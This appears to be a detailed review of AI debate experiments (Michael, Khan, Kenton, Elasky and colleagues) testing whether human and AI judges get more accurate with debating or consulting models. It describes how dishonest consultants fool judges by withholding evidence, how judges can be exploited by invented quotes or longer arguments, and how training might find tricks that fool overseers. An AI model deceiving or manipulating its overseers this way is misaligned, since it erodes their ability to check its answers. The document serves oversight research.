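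The researchers compared debate with consultancy, giving the lone consultant twice as much space per turn to make up for the missing opponent. They also ran both formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts, but the judges were human in every session.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
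| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debate took about two thirds as many words. Michael and colleagues estimated that accuracy could reach only about 92.5%, because some questions had faulty answer keys. Debate therefore closed more than half of the gap between consultancy and that limit. The statistical support is thin, however. The p-value was 0.04, and it rose to 0.049 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

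Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters, who faced an opponent, did so 16% of the time. The truth advantage in debate was 68 percentage points.

Judges were still overconfident. When they gave one answer a probability of at least 95% in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), given a few weeks after the results came out, Bowman called the figures both reassuring and worrying, because judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions after the debaters had practised for several hours a week over several months.

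An audience member then raised the critics' argument with Bowman, suggesting that the best strategy in such a game might be to hide falsehoods in the judge's blind spots. Bowman replied that he would use only a small group of heavily trained judges, and that a careful judge who is repeatedly fooled by the same fallacy will probably learn to resist it. If people have reasoning flaws they cannot unlearn, he said, "then none of this works".

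### How a consultant hides the evidence

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 13 sessions, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Roughly half of the 96 consultants were lying, so a little over a quarter of the liars won at least partly by withholding evidence.

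The researchers published one question in both formats to show the difference. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge has to say why. The correct answer is that he wants them as scapegoats. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, and a good quotation supports it. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

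The dishonest consultant repeated that line for much of an eleven-round session. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned that the police later arrest the Cubans, and called it a "tough sell". One of the consultant's long quotations showed Pashkov pocketing an invoice in the Cubans' room, but the consultant never mentioned that Pashkov later leaves it in a stolen car for the police to find. The judge suspected something was missing but did not know what to ask for, and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. In the debate, the honest side quoted the passage about the invoice in the third round, and the judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence.

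The consultant's best quotation was genuine, so verifying quotes could not have prevented this. An opponent who had read the story could.

### How judges went wrong in debates

About 24 of the 154 human debates ended in a wrong verdict. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of these, or about two debates. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could reply, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides.

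That last figure counts against a simple version of the critics' prediction, in which the smoother talker wins. But the sample was small, and the researchers who assigned the labels had also been debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues expect the honest side to make fewer mistakes as debaters improve, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. They also concede that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

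One published debate, about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", shows how an honest debater can lose. In the story, a court sends a prisoner named Casey to Jupiter to trade a set of emeralds for a secret held by scorpion-like creatures. The debate was over what the title means. According to the answer key, the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than people think. The dishonest debater had to argue that the creatures were tricking Casey and planned to hold him for ransom, and admitted early on that there was no direct evidence of this.

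The honest debater first said that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the opponent quoted the story to show that they had been on Mars. The honest debater then said that the creatures' queen was angry only because of Casey's link to another criminal, and the opponent pointed out that she had been snapping at her servants before she met him. Neither mistake had much to do with the title. But the judge, who had been at 50% a round earlier, wrote that the honest side had now been caught in a second "flat-out lie" and put 90% on the wrong answer.

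The honest debater had not read the story carefully, which let the opponent make two true and damaging points. The honest debater also never cited a passage about what Casey found on Jupiter to support their own answer. They did point out that nothing in the story supported the ransom plot, but by then the judge was weighing the debaters' honesty instead of their answers. Michael and colleagues had dropped the 2018 proposal's rule about punishing exposed misstatements because honest people make mistakes, but this judge applied something like it anyway and rewarded the dishonest debater.

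In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to manipulate. He called this a common worry and said that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point out the manipulation. In "Jupiter's Joke", a debater did expose false statements, but the opponent who had made them was arguing for the correct answer.

### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

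With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended a correct one. Some judges learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which often revealed the answer it was supposed to argue against. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have caused this weakness.

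It was also a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

When students argued instead of GPT-4, judges were right more often in debate (84%, up from 78%) and less often in consultancy (74%, down from 80%). Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that more skilled arguers help judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy. If so, the critics' prediction holds for a lone persuader but not for two opposed ones. But neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the trend, though it gave later researchers a good reason to vary persuasiveness deliberately.

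### Why did the result change?

Debate failed in 2022 and succeeded in 2023, but judges had genuine snippets of the story both times, so verified quotes cannot explain the difference. Judges also did better with debaters than with consultants, although debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Having two opposed people choose the passages seems to matter more than how much of the story they reveal.

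Length alone is also a doubtful explanation. The 2023 debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. Arnesen and colleagues compared one-turn and two-turn debates between AI models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and found that judges were equally accurate on both. Michael and colleagues argue, however, that a debater who knows the judge can always ask for another round has less reason to risk a lie.

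Skilled human debaters probably helped, but judges may not need them. Khan and colleagues later kept the story hidden and used AI debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. Practice at judging may also have mattered. The better half of the 2023 judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the researchers reviewed failed debates with the participants. Practice complicates the comparison with consultancy, because the team added that format only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, so judges had practised debate for longer.

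Hiding the story is the most plausible single cause. Judges who could search the text for five minutes were already right about 75% of the time without any arguments, so debaters had little to add. Judges who could not see it started at 50% and depended on the debaters for all their information about it. But the researchers also changed the comparison. They measured debate against quotations from both sides in 2022, and against a single advocate who lied half the time in 2023. No group in the 2023 experiment saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so debate's ten-point lead could come from the debaters' reasoning or from having two people choose the evidence.

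## Choosing more persuasive debaters: the 2024 experiment with hidden texts

The comparison between students and GPT-4 suggested that more skilled arguers help judges in debate and mislead them in consultancy, but it involved only two kinds of expert. Khan and colleagues built 20 AI debaters of different strengths, rated how persuasive each one was, and measured how accurate a judge was when each debated a copy of itself. The judge's accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate but fell with it in consultancy. Defenders of debate often cite the rise as evidence against the critics' prediction.

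### The rules of the debates

The questions again came from QuALITY, and the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. To avoid faulty answer keys, the researchers kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. They also required that fewer than half of the readers given only 45 seconds had answered correctly.

Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after seeing the earlier rounds. Apart from the answer they had to defend, both received the same instructions, which were to make an opening case, then attack the opponent's argument, then answer the opponent's attack. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so the total limit was 900 words in either format.

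Software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges believed invented ones just as readily until the researchers made the instructions stricter. AI judges also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, though the word limit reduced this bias. They sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers had them decide every debate twice, once in each order.

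These corrections matter to the critics' argument because a debater rewarded for winning might have learned to pad its arguments or invent quotations. The researchers found the judge's weaknesses themselves and fixed them in advance, so their results apply to a judge without those known faults.

### How the researchers varied persuasiveness

The debaters came from four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and its older GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Claude 2.1 and the older Claude 1.3 from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers strengthened some of them with best-of-N, using values of N up to 32. In each round it worked like this:

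1. The debater wrote N different arguments for its answer.
2. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read each argument next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely insisted on being right.
3. This scorer estimated how likely it was to choose the debater's answer.
4. The argument with the highest score went into the debate.

In one example, the debate was about a story in which a man named Gorb claims to be an alien. One debater was arguing that the narrator did not see Gorb as a hero. One candidate argument quoted the narrator's suspicions and his curt dismissal of Gorb, and the scorer gave it a 99.98% chance of winning. Another also quoted the narrator's remark that he could appreciate Gorb's "cleverness", and scored 95%. The procedure chose the first argument, so the judge did not see the remark that helped the other side. An opponent who had read the story could still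 bring up the remark in the next round.

In the second technique, critique-and-refine, a model that had read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft argument, a scorer picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its draft. Debaters using this technique were more persuasive than debaters with no help, but less persuasive than those using best-of-N.

The 20 debaters then played a tournament. Each met four opponents, usually of similar strength, and each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings and fixed the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection or revision at zero.

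Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, for example, had a rating of 79. Its expected win rate against plain Claude 2.1 was therefore:

1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61

Picking the best of four arguments gave a model a modest advantage over the same model without that step. When the two versions met in the tournament, the best-of-4 version won 60% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. On the same transcripts, it won 59% of the time with Claude 2.1 as judge and 55% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

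To measure judge accuracy, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

The main comparison used the strongest setup, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, for debaters and consultants alike.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
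| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between an AI judge that was guessing and one that had read the story. The AI judge's figures in the table come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400, with every AI judge the researchers tried.

The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on debates and consultancies. They were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. The difference was clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could question the experts (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates, which is surprising because it should have let them steer the debaters towards whatever they were unsure about.

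The human judges were also slightly underconfident in debates, unlike the overconfident judges of 2023. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge.

The researchers read every transcript that led a person to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it failed to answer its opponent properly. The judge's own false intuitions played a part in only 5%. Khan and colleagues conclude that weak debaters rather than weak judges limit accuracy, which suggests that better debaters would raise it further. But they looked only at debates that the wrong answer won. A dishonest debater that overlooked a winning trick would usually have lost, so the count would miss its mistake.

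### Why accuracy rose with persuasiveness

Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. At the top of the range, if a debater beats a copy of itself 75.6% of the time when it has the correct answer, the Elo formula implies that its rating is about 196 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

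The researchers report that judge accuracy correlated strongly with a debater's overall rating. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, although these judges were less accurate.

One likely reason is that the stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters invented more of their quotations. If a story contains more passages that support the right answer than the wrong one, a debater that is better at finding passages will gain more when it argues for the right answer. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the MNIST game.

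GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when it had also scored the arguments for best-of-N selection than when a different model, GPT-4-Base, had scored them. If best-of-N had worked mainly by judge hacking, finding arguments that exploited GPT-4-Turbo's quirks, it should have harmed accuracy most when GPT-4-Turbo was both scorer and judge. At this level of selection, the arguments GPT-4-Turbo found most convincing seem to have been mostly good ones.

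### Persuaders without an opponent

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, and those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because earlier training with human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selection would then have had more room to improve the dishonest consultants, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches the models would not normally take.

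Part of the decline follows from how often the judge agreed with the consultants. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. A judge that agrees 90% of the time must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts all of the right ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A later experiment with a less trusting judge found no clear trend in consultancy.

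The result still supports the critics on one-sided persuasion. Taking the majority of several AI verdicts raised accuracy by about four percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, and a judge in consultancy reads no opposing argument that might lead to a different verdict.

Human judges resisted the consultants better than the AI judge did. But as in 2023, they often failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which contributed to 74% of their wrong consultancy verdicts. When their questions turned up no contrary evidence, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

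### A better persuader or a better reader?

For these debaters and judges, the experiment contradicts the critics' prediction that persuasiveness lowers accuracy. But the choice of language model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, and the models differed in more than persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo was also better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at understanding a story and quoting it correctly. Greater capability could therefore explain both why a model won more debates and why it informed the judge better. The critics, however, are concerned with what happens when a given model comes under pressure to win.

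Best-of-N comes closer to testing that, since the model stays the same. Accuracy rose as the researchers applied more selection to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. For GPT-4-Turbo, however, more selection soon made little difference to win rates. In tournament matches between its best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions, none won more than 51.1% of a match with any of the three judges. Persuasiveness had hardly increased, so those matches cannot show how it affects accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls the trend "ambiguous" for models of this strength, and Kenton and colleagues, who used a wider range of tasks, found a more modest trend.

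There is less evidence about human judges. The researchers had people judge two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141). But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though the 139-point gap between those two was more than twice the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from AI judges, and people evidently find different things persuasive than AI judges do.

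Earlier rounds of the human study also cast doubt on the effect of selection. The researchers ran several preliminary experiments with GPT-4 debaters, one of them without best-of-N or revision. When people read debates as finished transcripts, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, and it was 88% with the final, most heavily selected debaters. Each experiment used different questions, so the comparison could hide small effects. Human judges still seem to have benefited from a better language model, but there is no evidence that selecting its most persuasive arguments helped them.

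Debate's advantage over consultancy does not depend on selecting persuasive debaters. Fleming reproduced it on a small budget in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, using debaters not optimised for persuasiveness.

### How much do the verified quotations explain?

A common objection is that the quotation software itself enforces some honesty, because a dishonest debater cannot pass off an invented passage as genuine. The 2023 experiment did not show whether judges learned more from the quotations or from the debaters' reasoning.

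Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately and together, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The judge was most accurate when the experts could use only quotations and least accurate when they could use only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because it gave the dishonest side more ways to be convincing. The 2022 experiment found a similar but small effect with human writers and judges.

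This is some of the best evidence for the critics in the study. It suggests that debate worked because it made two opponents search the story for evidence, and that their arguments about that evidence did some harm. Human judges seem to have focused on the evidence, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because debates that include them are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

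Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. They expect practical forms of debate to have something equivalent, such as quotations from trusted sources, experimental data in physics or access to simulators in mathematics. That is plausible for many questions, but an expert's knowledge often cannot be traced to a passage, and the researchers note that the same may be true of stronger models' knowledge.

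### Missing information and missing ability

The debaters in this experiment knew more than the judge but did not necessarily reason better. When GPT-4-Turbo both debated and judged, the judge could have answered most of the questions itself if it had seen the story. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" He said it was knowledge in this experiment but may be something else for tasks that require reasoning.

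The researchers had first tried debates without hidden information, which mostly failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of test questions, it did worse than when it answered the questions directly, except on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The researchers then had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between copies of GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Claude 2 was no more accurate with the debates than without them.

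They offer two explanations. A judge with all the information can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and Claude 2 may have been too weak to weigh the arguments. The second is a problem for a method meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Even with hidden stories, GPT-3.5-Turbo became a much less accurate judge when debates continued past the second round, but GPT-4-Turbo handled longer debates.

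In an online discussion of the paper, one author called these failures weak evidence because the team had spent only a few weeks on the attempts. The author proposed a better test, in which a new generation of models would debate in front of GPT-4 on questions they could answer much better than it could. If debate did not help GPT-4 there, the author would have less confidence in debate.

### Debaters who cannot choose their answer

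In every debate, one side had the correct answer and the other had a wrong one. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but in practice nobody can guarantee that either answer is correct. If a model proposes two wrong answers to a difficult question, the judge will still choose the more persuasive one and be wrong, however good the debate is. Kenton and colleagues later tested a version in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway.

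The choice of clear-cut questions is a further limitation. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the University of Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that tests with plainly right or wrong answers may reveal little about subjects that need nuance. The experiment cannot show whether a more persuasive debater would help a judge decide between two partly defensible positions.

Models assigned to defend a wrong answer also often conceded, even when instructed not to, because training with human feedback had inclined them to be honest. A concession makes the judge's task easy, so it raises accuracy without showing anything about the value of debate. The researchers rewrote their instructions to make concessions rarer, and advised others to optimize debaters for win rate rather than for the judge's accuracy. They acknowledge that debate may not suit models that are willing to deceive.

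A reader suggested repeating the experiment with models that had not had this training. An author replied that the team had tried the basic version of GPT-4, but the debate instructions were too hard for it to follow. The team would have liked to use models trained to be helpful but not honest or harmless, but AI companies did not offer access to any.

Reluctance alone does not explain why the truth advantage grew. Best-of-N selection discards unconvincing arguments, including concessions. The scorer's ratings varied more among arguments for wrong answers, so the dishonest side had more bad arguments to discard. If reluctance were the only source of the advantage, selection should have shrunk it.

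### Is best-of-N like training?

The main experiment did not train any of its debaters to win. It used best-of-N, which selects among a model's outputs without changing the model, although Quanta Magazine reported that the debaters "had been trained specifically to be persuasive". Whether best-of-N still resembles training is disputed.

A reader who discussed this publicly with the authors had expected "more persuasive" to refer to a stronger method, one that uses the judge's internal workings to calculate how to change an argument so that it wins more often. The study only selected among finished arguments, so the reader thought its result would apply much less widely. The reader granted that nobody can calculate such changes for a human judge.

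One author disagreed, calling best-of-N "a really good approximation" of reinforcement learning. Another called it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts" of such training, but agreed that real training could apply much more pressure and produce a wider range of ratings. The reader still called the selection weak.

The cautious answer fits the evidence better, because best-of-16 is poor at finding the rare tricks that critics expect training to discover. Suppose a model has a trick that always fools the judge, but uses it in only one argument out of 10,000. With 16 candidates per round, the trick will be available about once in 625 rounds, too seldom to affect the results. In training, a model that happens on the trick is rewarded and becomes more likely to use it again, so after enough rounds it may use it routinely. Best-of-16 is good at showing the effect of habits a model already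 has, such as quoting more or less often.

The scorer also rated each argument without access to the opponent's reply, whereas a debater in training would receive its reward after the whole debate. Training could therefore penalise an argument that sounds good until somebody answers it, which best-of-N as used here could not do. For this reason, training might favour honesty more than the experiment did.

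One author also considered what would happen if human debaters knew that their judge was a language model. The author expected them to try "weird adversarial strategies" and would not be surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The author did not think this would be strong evidence against debate, since language models were much easier to trick in this way than people. But people cannot judge as many debates as training requires, so developers who train models through debate will have to rely largely on AI judges.

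## Debate when the judge can see the whole problem

In the hidden-text experiments, debaters helped the judge partly by quoting a story it could not read. Critics of debate worry more about a judge that can read everything but reasons less well than the debaters. Quotations give such a judge little help, because it already has the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but this effect is much weaker with this kind of judge, and in some experiments it does not appear at all.

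### Nine tasks and four judges

The broadest early test came from Google DeepMind in 2024. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine question sets and gave each question one correct and one wrong answer. In three of the sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Those five covered exam questions, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, school maths and formal logic. The ninth combined text with images, which the judge could also see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

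Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all three kinds of task. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. When a text was hidden, debate beat it for every judge except the weakest. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
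| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as strong as the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped a little or not at all. The researchers suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions rather than judge arguments, so practice at judging might help. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), describes its results as consistent with this mixed picture.

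### When the AI chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy by looking separately at cases where the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge and 71% of the image questions. Judges were about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. Training an AI on those verdicts would reward its mistakes almost as reliably as its correct answers.

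The researchers then looked at debates in which one side defended the answer it had chosen and an opponent defended the other. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of the correct ones, and overall accuracy did not improve. When judges could see the whole problem, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

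Judges with equal accuracy can reward different numbers of mistakes, which matters for training. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 84 are correct. A judge who approves everything is right 84 times and rewards 16 mistakes. A judge who rejects ten correct answers and ten incorrect ones is also right 84 times, but rewards only six mistakes. The debate judges shifted towards the second pattern, which is why Kenton and colleagues count the result in debate's favour.

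### Do more persuasive debaters still help?

To test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, Kenton and colleagues rated how persuasive five debaters were: four models of different strength, and the strongest of them again with best-of-4 selection. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. When the text was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. When the judge could see everything, the ratings were closer together, accuracy varied little, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer showed no clear trend.

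Choosing the best of four arguments (best-of-4) raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly changing the judge's accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for training, since defenders of debate would hope to see accuracy rise. It does not support the critics' prediction either, because accuracy did not fall. Best-of-4 is also very light selection.

A small replication on maths problems found no clear evidence that debaters with higher ratings made judges more accurate. Seven models debated in front of four judges, using 100 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with a false solution written for each. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. The ratings also depended on the judge's model family. As a judge, GPT-3.5 sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and one of Meta's Llama models sided most often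 with a larger Llama. The ratings may therefore partly measure similarity to the judge, which has no obvious connection with truth.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) did find that the truth advantage grew with the debaters' persuasiveness on problems from the same set, in all four versions of debate they tried. They calculated this advantage from the judge's probabilities instead of from wins. Some of their debaters could use a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not. The judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% on its own, and 85% or 86% after debates in which both sides spoke at once.

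This is weak evidence for a general trend because it comes from only 100 questions, one judge and five debaters. The measure of persuasiveness also gives more weight to whichever answer debaters defend more successfully, so it depends partly on the truth advantage. Some of the slope could therefore come from the way the measure is calculated. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters in matches against other debaters.

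The same experiment supports the critics more on one-sided persuasion. A judge that read a single argument from one side did about as well as a judge working alone. When the judge could also question the consultant making the argument, the truth advantage fell by more than two thirds. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

When nothing was hidden, better debaters may have helped so little because the judge could not follow correct objections. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were on logic puzzles, which required following a chain of statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In the hidden-text experiment, honest debaters had more often lost by choosing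 poor quotations, a mistake that a better debater can avoid.

The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and some came closer to what critics describe. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

### Stronger critics for weaker judges

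By 2026, researchers could repeat the test with much more capable models and harder problems. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model. The critic read the solution and said whether it agreed and why, and then both sides gave two more rounds of speeches. The judge was a weaker model that could see the problem and the solution.

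The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, first testing five pairs of debater and judge. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 in three pairs and did not raise it in the other two. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds competition maths for three of the pairs. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format. The numbers in the names of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are sizes in billions of parameters.

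| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
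| Maths | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. In one of those five, gpt-oss on maths, the judge did as well when it saw only the solution, so debate only undid the harm of letting the proposer defend itself. On maths, that defence lowered all three judges' scores by 0.07 to 0.11. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that an unopposed proposer led judges to approve many more wrong solutions. Critics of debate predict this effect from persuasion, but adding a critic to oppose the proposer removed much of it.

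In the three cases where debate originally showed a gain, it reduced the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. In a test on the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution still produced worse results than debate, so the benefit did not come simply from more computation.

A faulty answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier work on another set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced much of this to faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but the judge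 was marked wrong because the programs failed the test. The researchers found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks and left the set out of their main experiments.

### The critic has to be the better checker

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. To test this, they measured how well the critic's decision to agree or disagree with a solution tracked whether it was correct, and did the same for the verdict of a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three original pairs that gained from debate. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse than the judge on code, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was better by only 0.007.

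A critic can solve more problems than the judge and still fail to meet this condition. The debater was the better solver in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing from debate. Every debater was also better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference does not predict where debate helps either.

The researchers tested the explanation by having a second copy of Qwen 122B, instead of the 35B model, judge the Qwen 122B debates on code. The judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors itself.

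The benefit of debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work out its own test. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge improved in consultancy, and the benefit fell to 0.07. Elasky and colleagues treat this lower figure as more reliable for this pair. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the benefit was 0.02 and no longer statistically significant.

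In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's score afterward was within 0.03 of the critic's. Debate raised the judge to about the critic's level but not beyond it. That is useful when the critic reports its findings honestly, but it would be much less reassuring if training gave the critic an incentive to mislead.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

The other proposed condition is that the judge must check what the critic says instead of accepting or summarising it as testimony. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted requests for 3 and 4. A judge that saw only the solution ran through the problem's examples and approved it. When a critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge tried a case that neither debater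 had worked through. The program built a tree with a total of 5 when asked for 3, so the judge rejected the solution.

The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on a simpler problem. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input, although it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved the solution with 99% confidence.

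To measure how common checking was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether a judge had done its own derivation or test. These are the rates among correct verdicts for the two pairs that gained nothing:

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B (code) | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
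| Qwen 4B (code) | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

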